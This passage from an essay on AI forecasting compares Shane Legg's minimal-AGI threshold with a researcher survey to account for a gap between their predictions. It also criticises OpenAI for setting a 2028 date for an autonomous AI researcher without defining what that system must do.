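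The other 19 years are harder to explain. Legg's threshold is far lower, since it leaves out physical work and doesn't require a machine to be cheaper than a person or better than a specialist. But he is also one optimistic researcher, and he gave his view two years after the survey. The definitions could explain all of the gap or hardly any of it. To find out, somebody would have to ask Legg when machines will be able to do every task, and ask the surveyed researchers when minimal AGI will arrive.

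Some forecasts set a date before defining what they predict. In 2025 Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came, according to The Decoder. Until OpenAI specifies what such a system must do without help, for how long and how well, nobody can show that it missed the target, because it could count whatever it has built by then as a success.
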